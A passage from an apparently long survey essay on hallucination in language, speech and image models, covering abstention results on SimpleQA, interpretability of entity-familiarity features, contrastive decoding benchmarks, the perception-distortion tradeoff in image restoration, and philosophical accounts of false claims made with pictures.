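| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

The check reduced wrong answers in every model, but it also lowered accuracy, so a developer seeking a high accuracy ranking would leave it out. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave wrong answers about equally often, although Gemini answered almost twice as many questions correctly. Claude avoided some errors by not answering a third of the questions. Kalai and colleagues used default settings and did not equalise costs, so they caution against reading the results as a controlled comparison between models.

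The models abstained more when the questions included a higher reward for abstaining. Their weights had not changed, so their prior and what they had learned about the facts had not changed either. This is good evidence that the decision to answer depends on more than the prior. But it does not show that the models learned to guess because of benchmarks, since nobody trained the same model under two grading schemes and compared the results.

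Telling a model the stakes was not enough to make it cautious. With a penalty of three points or more for each error, all four models had negative average scores, so they would have scored higher by abstaining every time. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) suggests other sources of overconfidence, including human raters who reward confident and detailed answers. A model made overconfident in these ways might not abstain when it should, even if every benchmark penalised errors.

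Speech and image systems can have similar incentives. If developers test a speech recogniser only on recordings that contain speech, an empty transcript never improves its score. A network that restores scans has to fill in every pixel, and marking a region as unknown does not improve its score on a measure of average error. Such systems may invent content partly because their tests do not reward leaving it out.

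Published hallucination rates can mislead because they divide by different totals. The website Live in the Future reports results for spring 2026 models on a test of factual knowledge by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. It gives GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%, which cannot both be shares of all questions. If the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly, GPT-5.5 was wrong on about 37% of all questions and gave no answer to about 6%. The site gives hallucination rates of 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. These figures are second-hand and deserve less weight than the SimpleQA results.

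### Features for known and unknown names

Researchers have also looked inside language models for what determines whether they answer or abstain. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders, the technique Aparin and colleagues used on Whisper, to Google's Gemma 2 models. They found some features that were active for athletes, films, songs and cities the model could answer questions about, and others that were active for unfamiliar ones. Strengthening the features for unfamiliar names made the chat version decline questions about famous ones, while strengthening those for familiar names made it invent details about unfamiliar ones. Because the autoencoders had been trained on the base model, these results suggest that post-training used a distinction the model had already learned.

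*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to decline a question are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model answered a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declined one about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers had made up. When they artificially activated the features for familiar names, the model claimed that Batkin played chess.

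The same mechanism can fail without interference. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a well-known paper he did not write. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that his name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, although the model could not recall his papers. The prior could then supply a plausible title.

If this mechanism is common, a model should answer correctly about famous people, decline to answer about completely unknown ones, and invent most about people whose names it has learned but whose details it has not. This would modify the first prediction of the prior account, because invention would not simply increase as evidence becomes weaker. However, the evidence comes from selected examples and a few models, all now old.

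The nearest equivalent in speech recognition to Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal mechanism is Whisper's no-speech probability. Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer unless something suppresses the refusal, whereas Whisper writes text by default and outputs nothing only when the no-speech signal is strong enough. Even then, Whisper can still output a stock phrase, much as a familiar name can suppress a language model's refusal.

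Image generators normally have no way of declining to produce an image. Many impossible pictures are unstable during a diffusion model's final steps, but the model still finishes them.

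## Do the same remedies work in all three?

If a learned prior supplies content that the input does not support, giving the input more weight should reduce invention. Engineers do this for text, pictures and sound with the same formula. They run a model with the input and again without it, then combine the two scores it gives each possible output:

adjusted score = (1 + w) × score with the input − w × score without the input

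The scores are log probabilities, up to a constant, and w sets the strength of the correction. The score without the input estimates the prior, so by Bayes' rule the formula raises the likelihood to the power 1 + w and leaves the prior unchanged.

Suppose a model is captioning a picture of broccoli and carrots. With the picture, it gives "fork" a probability of 0.5 as the next word and "carrot" 0.4. Without the picture, it gives "fork" 0.6 and "carrot" 0.1, because captions that mention broccoli often mention a fork. The picture makes "carrot" more likely, but not enough to overtake "fork". With w = 1, "fork" scores 2 × (−0.69) − (−0.51) = −0.87 and "carrot" scores 2 × (−0.92) − (−2.30) = 0.46. If these are the only candidates, the probability of "carrot" rises from 44% to 79%.

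Classifier-free guidance, a common way to make image generators follow their prompts, applies the formula to the slopes that a diffusion model estimates with and without the prompt. Context-aware decoding applies it to a language model's predictions with and without a document. Visual contrastive decoding compares a model's scores given a picture with its scores given a noisy copy, and audio-aware decoding compares scores with and without an audio clip.

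The formula can only amplify a difference between the two scores. It does not help with an unseen birthday, because the prompt holds no evidence about the date. If an image generator has learned to ignore words about time when it draws a clock, its scores for the hands will be almost the same with and without the prompt, so guidance will not move the hands. Context-aware decoding also favours faithfulness over factuality, since it pushes the answer towards the document even when the document is wrong and the model's memory is right.

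The correction can also favor the wrong word. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *CONCOR* that it helps the right word only if taking away the input lowers that word's score more than the wrong word's. Suppose the comparison uses a noisy picture in which the orange of the carrots still shows, and the model gives "fork" and "carrot" 0.45 each. The formula then treats the clear picture as evidence for "fork" and raises that word's probability from 56% to 61%.

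### Tests on pictures

Chen and colleagues used 2,000 photographs to test whether the correction favours the right object. For each photograph, the model chose between an object in the picture and four that were absent, some of which often appear in similar scenes. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, an older open vision-language model. The methods differ in how they weaken the input to get the second score.

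| Weakened input | Correction favoured the right object | Accuracy, w = 1 | Accuracy, w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no correction) | – | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| Noisy picture (visual contrastive decoding) | 41.6% | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| Misleading instruction | 93.6% | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| Only the least informative parts of the picture | 74.7% | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| Picture representation altered using attention | 98.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% |

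A larger w helped the two methods whose correction nearly always favoured the right object and hurt the other two. This fits the formula, but it does not show that the misleading instruction is reliable. On a larger version of another model, InstructBLIP, that method cut accuracy from 21.8% to 12.8%. The accuracies also come from answers sampled at random according to the model's probabilities. They would also rise if a correction only made the model more likely to give the answers it already favoured, or if the model always chose its likeliest answer.

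That possibility matters because most contrastive methods also discard any word much less probable than the most likely one. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) argues that this rule makes sampling behave almost like always choosing the most likely word, and that this accounts for much of the improvement. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, tested the argument by measuring the share of image captions that named an absent object, as Rohrbach and colleagues had. On LLaVA, the share was 57.4% with ordinary sampling, 57.2% with visual contrastive decoding and 50.0% when the model always chose the most likely word. Always choosing the most likely word also gave the best results on two newer models, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.

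Bendre and colleagues then replaced the contrastive correction with random numbers of similar size. The share of faulty captions on LLaVA fell to 51.4%, lower than with the real correction. On yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present, visual contrastive decoding pushed 96.5% of LLaVA's wrong "yes" answers further towards "yes". Even with a noisy picture, the model's internal activity held much of the information about which objects were there, so subtracting the noisy picture's scores from the original's cancelled much of the evidence the method was supposed to amplify.

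One of the three contrastive corrections tested does carry some information about hallucination, contrary to the conclusion that none of them do. Keeping only the least informative parts of the picture raised the scores of objects that were present by an average of 0.85 on LLaVA, and those of absent objects by 0.27. Probabilities depend on the differences between scores, so this correction favoured the objects that were present, as Chen and colleagues also found. The other two models showed the same pattern. However, the correction still produced more faulty captions than always choosing the most likely word.

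### MISHAP-Bench

*MISHAP-Bench*, by Soi, Segalini and colleagues (2026), is the broadest comparison in sound. Its 12,000 questions, written with the help of a language model, cover 3,000 clips of music, speech and other sounds, and each is designed to invite an invented answer. Half are about the clip itself, such as how many times a cat meows in a recording of a doorbell. The other half ask for related facts, such as what a made-up reference book says about a drum. A model can avoid hallucinating if it gives a supported answer, corrects the premise or responds that it cannot tell.

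Another language model judged the answers. It agreed with human annotators on 90.1% of a sample, but Soi and colleagues had refined its instructions on the same sample, so agreement on new answers may be lower. None of the ten models did well. The hallucination rate was 36.1% for the open model Qwen2.5-Omni, 36.5% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and 74.8% for MiMo-Audio, the worst.

The remedies need access to a model's scores, so they could be tested on only eight models. Only audio-aware decoding was designed for sound. Visual contrastive decoding was developed for images, and here it compared each clip with a noisy copy. The other two came from text models. Minimal test-time intervention applies a correction only when the model's prediction of the next word is uncertain, and gets its second score by telling the model to ignore the audio. DoLa compares the network's final layer with an earlier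 one and does not alter the input. The table gives the percentage of answers that contained a hallucination.

| Model | No remedy | Audio-aware decoding | Visual contrastive decoding | Minimal intervention | DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 53.6 | 49.0 | 48.3 | 55.3 | 53.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 36.1 | 35.9 | 38.3 | 35.7 | 38.5 |
| Kimi-Audio | 50.5 | 32.8 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 45.9 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 64.2 | 48.9 | 61.2 | 66.2 | 66.7 |
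| Step-Audio 2 mini | 71.8 | 68.5 | 67.4 | 74.2 | 66.7 |
| MiMo-Audio | 74.8 | 56.0 | 74.5 | 75.3 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 63.6 | 54.3 | 64.4 | 63.6 | 62.4 |
| Covo-Audio | 61.3 | 43.6 | 61.9 | 68.3 | 60.1 |

Audio-aware decoding lowered the rate in all eight models, cutting the average from 59.5% to 48.6%. Visual contrastive decoding left the average at about 58% and DoLa at about 59%, while minimal intervention raised it to 61%. Audio-aware decoding probably did not help by steering models towards the most likely word, since six of the eight already chose that word at every step without any remedy.

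With visual contrastive decoding, every model made fewer unsupported claims about the content of speech clips, but the results for music and other sounds were mixed. Soi and colleagues suggest that noise damages the cues in those other clips without separating supported answers from merely plausible ones. *Adaptive Perturbation Selection for Contrastive Audio Decoding* (2026) similarly argues that the best way to weaken a clip depends on the task, because tasks rely on different features of the sound.

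The methods from text work failed for different reasons. Minimal intervention corrects only words that the model generates with low confidence, so it misses anything invented with high confidence. DoLa assumes that facts become clearer in a network's later layers, but that is little evidence of whether the network is using the sound. Both methods made every model invent more about the content of speech clips.

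Even the success of audio-aware decoding does not show that the models listened more closely, because the method also reduced errors on many questions about outside facts, which the clip could not answer. It runs the model a second time with the question but without the audio, then subtracts that run's score. This weakens the influence of a misleading question as well as that of the learned prior. Soi and colleagues also told the model to focus on the audio in both runs, which may account for some of the gain.

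### When hesitation counts as an error

*How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had already tested the same four methods on three audio models, using multiple-choice questions with correct answers. As a baseline, each model always chose the most likely word. Audio-aware decoding raised Qwen2.5-Omni's average on a perception test from 69.6% to 82.7%, but Audio Flamingo 3's only from 74.2% to 76.8%. The reverse happened on MISHAP-Bench, where the method barely changed Qwen2.5-Omni's hallucination rate but lowered Audio Flamingo 3's by 15 points.

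The difference may come from how the tests score hesitation. Lin and colleagues sorted Qwen2.5-Omni's wrong answers by type. On average, audio-aware decoding and the noisy-clip method corrected 41.2% of answers that claimed there was no audio and 34.2% of guesses and refusals, compared with 22.8% of wrong answers that gave reasons and 19.1% of flat assertions. Without the clip, the model tends to produce words such as "Hmm" or "Sorry", so subtracting its scores without the clip makes it hesitate less. This leads to more correct answers on a multiple-choice test. In MISHAP-Bench, admitting ignorance is often the right response, so a cautious model gains little from being pushed to answer.

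### Transcription and speech synthesis

Researchers have mostly tried to stop Whisper from inventing text in other ways, by training it on silence or editing its internal activity. Meng and colleagues used a closely related formula in speech recognition, subtracting a recogniser's estimated prior, but they did so to use an outside language model in its place.

The formula would probably not help with a recording of an empty room if the comparison input were a silent clip. The two inputs are nearly the same, so their scores would almost cancel out and "thank you" would still score highest. A comparison clip that contains speech might work better, because Whisper's no-speech marker should then score higher for the empty room than for the comparison. The correction would still sit outside the model's weights, though, and Zolkepli objects to such remedies because they disappear when someone runs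 Whisper on software that lacks them.

*Experience-Calibrated Contrastive Decoding for Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based Text-to-Speech* applies contrastive decoding to speech synthesis. According to the paper, always choosing the likeliest piece of sound can make this kind of text-to-speech model repeat itself. The side effect that improved picture captions could therefore make synthetic speech worse, much as a more thorough search gave Whisper more loops and stock phrases.

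### What a shared remedy would reveal about the cause

Engineers can run almost any model with and without its input, so being able to use one formula on text, pictures and sound is not evidence of a shared cause. Better scores are not enough either, since random numbers also improved them on LLaVA. A stronger test is to change the relevant evidence and see whether the output changes.

Ra, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Relevant Evidence Decoding for Audio-Visual Hallucination Mitigation*, tested models that receive video with sound. They replaced either the sound or the picture and checked whether the answer changed when it should. When a model received only the sound or only the picture, whichever the question needed, it was right both before and after the change 59.7% of the time. When it received both, the figure fell to 44.0%, and replacing the irrelevant one changed 17.0% of answers.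 Existing contrastive methods showed a similar pattern, even where they improved accuracy. A model can give a correct answer based on the wrong evidence, for example by saying that it hears a violin because it sees one.

Ra and colleagues ask the model which kind of evidence a question needs and strengthen only that part. This raised Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on one test from 82.2% to 89.2%. In *MAD*, Chung, Kim and colleagues (2026) also let the model set the strength of the correction for sound and picture, and report improvements of 2.0% to 8.7% on two tests. These gains suggest that the models had useful evidence but gave it too little weight.

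If the formula reduced errors in all three fields, with side effects ruled out, that would be good evidence that the models share a tendency to override evidence in their input. It would not explain why they underuse their input, and the reasons may differ between Whisper transcribing an empty room and an image generator drawing a clock. The result also would not help explain the doubled bowel loop if the scanner never recorded the detail needed to rule it out, because the formula would have no evidence to amplify. Failure in one field would be weak evidence against a shared cause, because the weakened input may have been a poor substitute for no input.

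### Detecting errors by disagreement

Another remedy is to generate several outputs and distrust the parts that differ. For language models, a method called semantic entropy asks the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, then

semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0, and ten different birthdays have an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.3. The equivalent for pictures is to restore an image many times and measure how much each pixel varies. The pixels of the grey shoe, for example, would vary a lot.

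Both methods miss errors that a model makes consistently. Samples can agree because the prior is strong, as in the surname example. In the lesion example, where healthy tissue has a probability of 0.95, there is a 36% chance that all 20 restorations will show it. Samples can also agree because the model learned a popular misconception, or because it overrides the evidence in the same way each time, as when it keeps counting two ears on a four-eared rabbit. A network that returns the same restoration every time shows no variation, even if it invented much of the image.

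When Kalai and colleagues ran the two-answer check on SimpleQA, about a third of the wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 passed it, as did about two thirds of those from Claude Opus 4.5. Claude had already declined more questions, so it may have been more consistent in the wrong answers it did give.

Catching consistent errors requires a check from outside the model. In *OmniHallu*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) break a caption or prompt into separate claims and have several other models check each claim against the picture, video or audio. They tested this on six tasks, using a score out of 100 that balances missed errors against false alarms. The method scored 83.0 for captions of pictures and 81.8 for generated pictures, but 74.1 for descriptions of sound and 73.4 for generated sound. They attribute part of the gap to the checking models available for sound, which are much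 smaller than those for pictures.

Checkers can make the same mistakes as the model they check. For example, if several vision-language models vote on the four-eared rabbit, they might well all count two ears.

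## When is invented content an error?

A checker can remove invented content only if someone has decided that it counts as an error, and people judge the same kind of invention differently across tasks. For each of ten cases, the table gives the reference, whether there is a source, how many outputs a reasonable user would accept, and whether that user wants any invention.

| Case | Reference | Source? | Acceptable outputs | Invention wanted? |
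|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Words transcribed from silence | the recording | yes, the recording | one, an empty transcript | no |
| 2. A summary that adds a true fact the article lacks | the article, or the world | yes, the article | many | depends on the reader |
| 3. A false date given from memory | the world | no | one date, or "I don't know" | no |
| 4. A short story | none | no | countless | yes |
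| 5. An enlarged CT scan with an extra bowel loop | the patient's body | yes, the coarse scan | one anatomy | no |
| 6. A scan from which a real lesion has disappeared | the patient's body | yes, the measurements | one anatomy | no |
| 7. An enlarged family portrait with invented eyelashes | the person's face, roughly | yes, the small photograph | many | yes |
| 8. A picture of "a house" with a red door nobody mentioned | the prompt | no, only a request | countless | yes |
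| 9. A photo-style image with a six-fingered hand | what hands are usually like | no | countless, nearly all with five fingers | yes, but not a sixth finger |
| 10. A synthetic voice that adds a word to its script | the script | yes, the script | one series of words, spoken in many ways | in the delivery, not the words |

Whether invention is welcome depends more on how many outputs are acceptable than on whether there is a source. The scan and the portrait both start from a small picture, but only the family wants the program to add detail. A learned prior supplies something plausible, which is good enough if almost any plausible output will do, as with the house. But a birthday has only one right date, so a plausible guess is almost always wrong.

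An input can fix some features of an output and leave others open. If a script reads "take the tablets with food" and a synthetic voice says "take the two tablets with food", the extra word is an error. The voice also needs a pitch and a speed, which the script does not specify. Likewise, a request for an image of a house with a blue door fixes the colour of the door but leaves the roof to the model.

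The six-fingered hand is harder to classify because there is no particular hand to compare it with. For such images, *Hallucinations in medical devices* proposes the anatomical knowledge in the training data as the ground truth. By that standard, an image can be wrong without contradicting any fact about an individual. Some people do have six fingers, but few people who ask for a picture of a hand would accept one that shows six. If a third of a model's hands had six fingers, the collection as a whole would also be wrong, because it would overstate how common such hands are.

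### Why realistic restoration has to invent

Suppose a small photograph shows that one of two neighbouring pixels in an enlarged version should be dark eyelash (brightness 0) and the other skin (brightness 10), but not which is which. A program that made both pixels medium grey (brightness 5) would be wrong by 5 on each, so its total squared error would always be 25 + 25 = 50. A program that placed the eyelash at random would have no error half the time and a squared error of 100 + 100 = 200 the other half, or 100 on average.

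By this measure, the random choice is on average twice as inaccurate as the grey smear, but it looks like part of a face. The smear, like the grey shoe, looks unreal, so a viewer could tell that a program had produced it. A realistic result needs a sharp eyelash somewhere, but the photograph doesn't show where.

Blau and Michaeli (2017) prove in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* that this conflict is general. They measure accuracy by distortion, the average difference between a restored picture and the original. They measure realism by how well the best possible judge could tell restored pictures from real ones, whether or not the restored ones resemble their originals. A program that ignored its input and returned real photographs at random would be perfectly realistic and very inaccurate. When the input does not determine the original, past a certain point a program can improve its realism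 or its accuracy only by worsening the other. This limit exists for every measure of distortion.

Freirich and colleagues worked out the exact cost for squared error in 2021. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) gives their result as

D(P) = D* + (max{P* − P, 0})²

Here P measures how far the restored pictures, as a group, are from real ones, and D(P) is the smallest average squared error possible at that distance. D* and P* are the error and the distance for a program that always returns the average of the possible originals. In the eyelash example, D* is 50 and P* is √50, or about 7.1. Perfect realism means P = 0, which gives an error of 50 + 50 = 100, as above. Halving the distance raises the error only from 50 to 62.5. P*² is never larger than D*, so perfect realism at most doubles the smallest possible squared error.

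Choosing the single most probable original avoids the grey smear but can erase things, as when a network draws healthy tissue over a rare lesion. Blau and Michaeli built pictures from 100 small tiles, drawn from a collection in which ten out of eleven tiles held a handwritten digit and the rest were blank. They added noise and then computed the most probable original for each tile. The noisier the pictures, the more tiles came back blank. Handwritten digits all differ slightly while blank tiles are identical, so with enough noise a blank becomes the most probable single original.

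### The eyelash and the bowel loop

Sampson and Melchior describe hallucination as the intended mechanism by which restoration programs produce realistic pictures. In the family portrait, hallucination is helpful. The family already knows that their grandmother had eyelashes, and nobody will make a decision based on where each one was. They would be happy with any of many slightly different faces, as long as she is recognisable.

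A radiologist looks at a scan to find out something about the patient that nobody knows yet, such as whether there is a second loop of bowel or a patch of plaque. These details are correct only if they match the patient's own anatomy. An invented detail in the scan replaces information the radiologist needs, whereas the invented detail in the portrait concerns something viewers don't need to learn from the picture.

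The required standard therefore depends on the use. If the police tried to identify a suspect by his eyebrows in an enlarged photograph, the enlargement would have to show their real shape. *Hallucinations in medical devices* similarly distinguishes impactful hallucinations, which make a device perform worse, from benign ones, which have no significant effect. According to the paper, a benign hallucination can become impactful if someone later relies on it when deciding on the patient's care.

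Blau and Michaeli name medical imaging as a field where accuracy is key. But a low average error does not make a scan safe, because the averaging that produces it may blur a small lesion into the surrounding tissue. In *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff*, Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2019) also consider how often a program misclassifies the restored images, for example as healthy or diseased. They prove that distortion, unnaturalness and classification error cannot all be minimized at once. The best scan for finding a lesion may therefore be neither the most accurate on average nor the most realistic.

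A radiologist who suspects that older software has smoothed a lesion too much can turn the smoothing off. But if newer software replaces the lesion with convincing healthy tissue, the image gives the radiologist no reason to suspect it.

### Do people make claims with pictures?

The extra bowel loop seems false, not just unwanted. It can be false only if a scan can make or support a claim about a patient. Philosophers have discussed claims made with pictures mainly by asking whether people can lie with pictures.

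On 9 August 1997, the British newspaper *The Mirror* printed an edited photograph in which Diana, Princess of Wales, and Dodi Fayed seemed about to kiss. In the original, Fayed was facing another way. The philosopher Emanuel Viebahn argues in *How pictures can lie* (2019) that the newspaper lied. He means this in a narrow sense that excludes other kinds of deception, such as packing a suitcase by the window so that the neighbours expect a journey. Many philosophers think that a liar has to say something, which seems to require words. On that view, the newspaper only misled its readers.

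Viebahn's argument depends on what a deceiver can later deny. In his example, Anne asks Bert whether he is going to a party, and Bert, who plans to go after work, wants her to think he isn't. If he answers "I have to work late", he can later insist that he never said he would miss the party, but he can't if he answers "I'm not going". Viebahn thinks *The Mirror* likewise could not plausibly deny having claimed that the couple were about to kiss. He concludes that lying means intentionally committing oneself to something one believes to be false, whether in words or in pictures. An unedited photograph of two people facing each other could mislead viewers into thinking that they were talking, without being a lie.

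Critics reply that excuses are always available. A newspaper could say that it had only printed what an agency sent, just as someone caught in a spoken lie could claim to have been repeating gossip. These excuses are weak, but so is Bert's, since Anne had asked about the party and his answer was clearly meant to settle the matter. The critics therefore hold that a liar conveys a falsehood explicitly, while a misleader implies it. Pictures can also imply things, as when a film shows a murderer leading his victim through a door and leaves the audience to infer the killing. On this account *The Mirror* still lied, because the edited photograph showed the two faces about to meet.

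These two positions disagree about what makes a faked photograph a lie, but both accept that people make claims with photographs. Ordinary speakers seem to agree. In *An empirical perspective on pictorial lies*, Viebahn and Wiegmann (2023) asked 623 people about cases of insincere communication in words and pictures, and found that ordinary usage of "lie" allows for lying with pictures. The experiment is evidence only about how people use the word, but theorists on both sides agree that a definition of lying should fit that usage.

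Whether a picture is accurate depends on its target, the scene that someone uses it to depict. The target of a hospital scan is one patient's body on one day. The picture of "a house" has no target, so its red door cannot be inaccurate. If an estate agent uses the same picture to advertise a particular house with a green door, the red door becomes a false claim. Doodles and assembly diagrams also have no target in this sense, because nobody uses them to report how something looks.

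Lewerentz and Viebahn (2023), in *Truth and directness in pictorial assertion*, use the idea of a target to explain how someone can make a false claim with an accurate, unedited picture. For example, a hotel might advertise a quiet beach with a photograph from before the motorway was built. They also find something fishy about true claims made with outdated pictures. If the motorway had never been built, the photograph would still be accurate, but only because the beach happened not to change. Similarly, when a network fills a gap in a scan with typical anatomy and guesses correctly, the picture matches the patient, but not because the scanner measured that part of the body.

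The extra bowel loop is a false claim but not a lie. A hospital that puts the scan in a patient's file presents it as a picture of that patient, and its staff believe it is accurate. The hospital, or perhaps the manufacturer, is making the claim, so the network doesn't have to believe or intend anything. The family that frames the portrait claims much less. They present it as a picture of their grandmother, which it is, and nobody would think they were claiming that she had a particular number of eyelashes.

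Transcripts and synthetic voices attribute words to somebody. Whisper added a sentence about softened butter to its transcript of an AphasiaBank speaker, and anyone who filed that transcript would have been claiming that the speaker had said it. Similarly, an extra word from a synthetic voice may commit the scriptwriter to something they never wrote.

### Photographs as evidence

People also trust photographs for a reason that does not depend on anyone's claims. Walton (1984), in *Transparent Pictures*, argues that photographs are transparent, so someone who looks at a photograph of Abraham Lincoln literally sees Lincoln. *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs* sets out two of his reasons. First, a photograph depends on the scene, so if an ancestor had smiled instead of frowning, her photograph would have looked different. Second, that dependence does not pass through anyone's beliefs. A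 painter who thought she was frowning would have painted a frown even if she was smiling, but a camera records whatever is in front of it.

Many philosophers reject the claim that we literally see Lincoln when we look at a photograph of him. Gregory Currie and Noël Carroll object that someone who sees a cup on a table can tell where it is in relation to themselves, while someone looking at the photograph cannot place Lincoln anywhere in the room. Magnus replies in *Generative AI and photographic transparency* (2023) that photographs, like ordinary sight and unlike paintings, still do not depend on an artist's beliefs. Walden also rejects literal seeing in *Transparency and Two-Factor Photographic Appreciation* (2016), and thinks that Walton undervalued the advantages of photographs as evidence.

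The enlarged scan meets Walton's condition only in part. The coarse scan recorded the broad outline of the bowel, so a different outline would have produced a different picture. But if the coarse scan fits one loop or two equally well, the network would have drawn the same picture in either case. A radiologist who trusts the whole picture as they would a photograph will also trust the second loop, even though the network would have drawn it whether or not the patient had one.

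Generated details can still depend on real people, as an example from Magnus shows. He asked an image generator for a historically accurate portrait of Lincoln in a funny hat and got a recognisable Lincoln with something like a pom-pom on the back of his head. Lincoln's features in the picture depended on Lincoln himself, because the training data included photographs of him, and not on what Magnus believed about them. If Lincoln had lost his nose as a boy, the portrait would probably have shown it. By the same reasoning, the second loop of bowel depends on the real anatomy of the people in the training data. It is evidence of what bowels are usually like, but the hospital files it as evidence of what one patient's bowel is like.

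Magnus distinguishes generated pictures from photographs using a further condition of Walton's, about the mistakes people are likely to make. Walton imagined a machine that takes in light and prints a description of the scene. Reading the description would not count as seeing, partly because it would lead to the wrong kind of errors. A reader might mistake a house for a hearse because the words look alike, while someone looking at a house is more likely to mistake it for a barn. Similarly, when Magnus misspelled Abraham Lincoln's name as "Ehbruham Lynkon", the image generator produced a man who looked little like Lincoln.

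Whisper is close to an audio version of Walton's machine. Its sentence about butter came from the words already in the transcript, and nobody listening to the recording would have made that mistake. A network that enlarges scans makes visual errors, such as drawing two loops where there is one. A person squinting at a blurred image might make the same mistake. This may be partly why such errors are hard to notice.

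Magnus also discusses Regina Rini's worry that convincing fakes could weaken photographs as evidence. If any picture might be a forgery, viewers have to trust whoever shows it to them, as they would a witness. Magnus replies that viewers can still investigate how a picture was made. For a scan, this would require the hospital to keep the coarse original and a record of what the network did to it.

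### Does the error lie in how people present and use an output?

Several of these examples suggest that an invented detail is harmless in itself and becomes an error only when someone presents it as something it isn't. A short story published as fiction in a magazine would be a fabrication if it ran as a news report. An invented picture of a house would be misleading if an estate agent used it to advertise a real house. How a picture was made seems to matter less, since people can also mislead with a real, unaltered photograph by reusing it in a different context, as Newman and Schwarz point out in *Misinformed by images*. Aperture's *What Is Realism in the Age of AI* similarly criticises "Made with AI" labels for assuming that people can normally tell which photographs are real without knowing why somebody made or circulated them.

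Whether invented content is an error depends on more than how it is presented, so a warning does not always remove the error. Suppose a transcription service printed "may contain words nobody said" above every transcript. It would no longer be claiming that somebody had spoken in the empty room, and a careful reader would not assume that somebody had. The transcript would still be bad, because the reader wanted to know what was said. A short story, by contrast, loses nothing if the cover says that it is fiction. The six-fingered hand can also be a failure when nobody is claiming that such a hand exists, for example on a poster for a nail salon.

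A warning about the whole output also doesn't identify which parts are invented. A map like the one Sampson and Melchior made for galaxies would be more useful, because it marks the pixels determined by the prior. A radiologist could then treat those pixels as unmeasured, and the hospital would be making a smaller claim that is more likely to be true. Changing the presentation would help, but it would not show whether the patient has one loop of bowel or two.

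The lesion that disappeared is a different problem, because the network may not have added anything that looks invented. The writer of a report can leave out a lesion without denying that there is one. But a scan has a brightness at every pixel, so if the lesion is missing, something else must appear in its place. If that is healthy tissue, anyone who presents the scan as a picture of the patient is making a false claim about that spot. The only way to avoid this is to leave the area blank or mark it as unknown.

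For the false date, presentation affects how much a listener relies on the answer and how much one can blame the speaker, but not whether the answer is correct. Someone who says "3 July, but I'm guessing" misleads nobody, and in a pub quiz the guess is welcome. The date is still wrong if the birthday is in autumn.

The most defensible version of this view is therefore that the use of an output determines what it should be compared with and how closely it has to match. Whether it matches is a question of fact, which no label can change. The developer of a program that enlarges photographs usually does not know whether a customer will frame the result or send it to the police, so an invented eyebrow can be acceptable when the program draws it and become an error when the customer sends the picture to the police.

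## Can one definition cover every case?

If the right comparison for an output depends on its use, a general definition could let each user choose the comparison. Liu and colleagues propose such a definition, which requires anyone who reports a hallucination to specify three things. The reference world model is whatever counts as the truth for the task, such as a source document, a database, a chess position or the real world. The view is the part of that model available to the system. The conflict policy determines which source prevails when two disagree. Each claim in the output is then true, false or unknown. The output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false, and unknown claims do not count.

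In one example from Liu and colleagues, a user writes that Freedonia lies on the east coast, above New York, and asks for its capital. The system retrieves an article saying that Freedonia is a fictional country in the Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup* and has no real capital. The model replies that the capital is Freedstadt, on the eastern coast, and that the country has two million people. Liu and colleagues' policy is to let the retrieved article override everything else, so the claims about Freedstadt are false and the population is unknown. If the policy favoured the user's description instead, nothing in the reply would clearly be false, so whether the reply counts as a hallucination depends on which source the policy favours.

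Yang and colleagues, who built the OmniHallu checker, use a stricter test. They count an output as hallucinated if it contains any claim that the input contradicts or does not support.

The definition in *Hallucinations in medical devices* also depends on the person looking at the output. A hallucination is an error plausible enough to fool that person, whether its effect is impactful or benign. Obvious errors that can be traced to the device, such as the lines across some CT images, are not hallucinations. How plausible an error must be probably varies with the observer and the task, and the paper does not set a threshold. The definition includes plausibility because it determines how many errors staff miss. Suppose an old program makes 10 serious errors in 1,000 scans and radiologists catch 9, while a new program makes 4 and they catch only 1. The new program makes fewer errors, but three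 affect patients instead of one.

*DREAM* (Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues, 2025) gives the narrowest of the five definitions, for nuclear medicine, where scanners record radioactive tracers in the body. The definition covers only realistic abnormalities or artefacts that a reference scan shows to be false. *DREAM* excludes uniform shifts in brightness and real lesions that the system has replaced with normal tissue, and classes both as general errors or biases.

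Jin and colleagues define hallucination for methods that restore images from incomplete measurements. They count content as hallucinated if the method introduced or greatly amplified it, it looks like a meaningful part of the picture instead of random noise, and it is unfaithful to the original. Type I hallucinations are artefacts that a viewer can often identify from the restored picture alone. Type II hallucinations are details that look reasonable but do not match the original. Blur and missing texture are errors, but not necessarily hallucinations.

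### Verdicts on the ten cases

The table applies each definition in its original wording. A dash marks a case too far outside the definition's subject for the wording to make sense. The second column uses the references already given for the ten cases.

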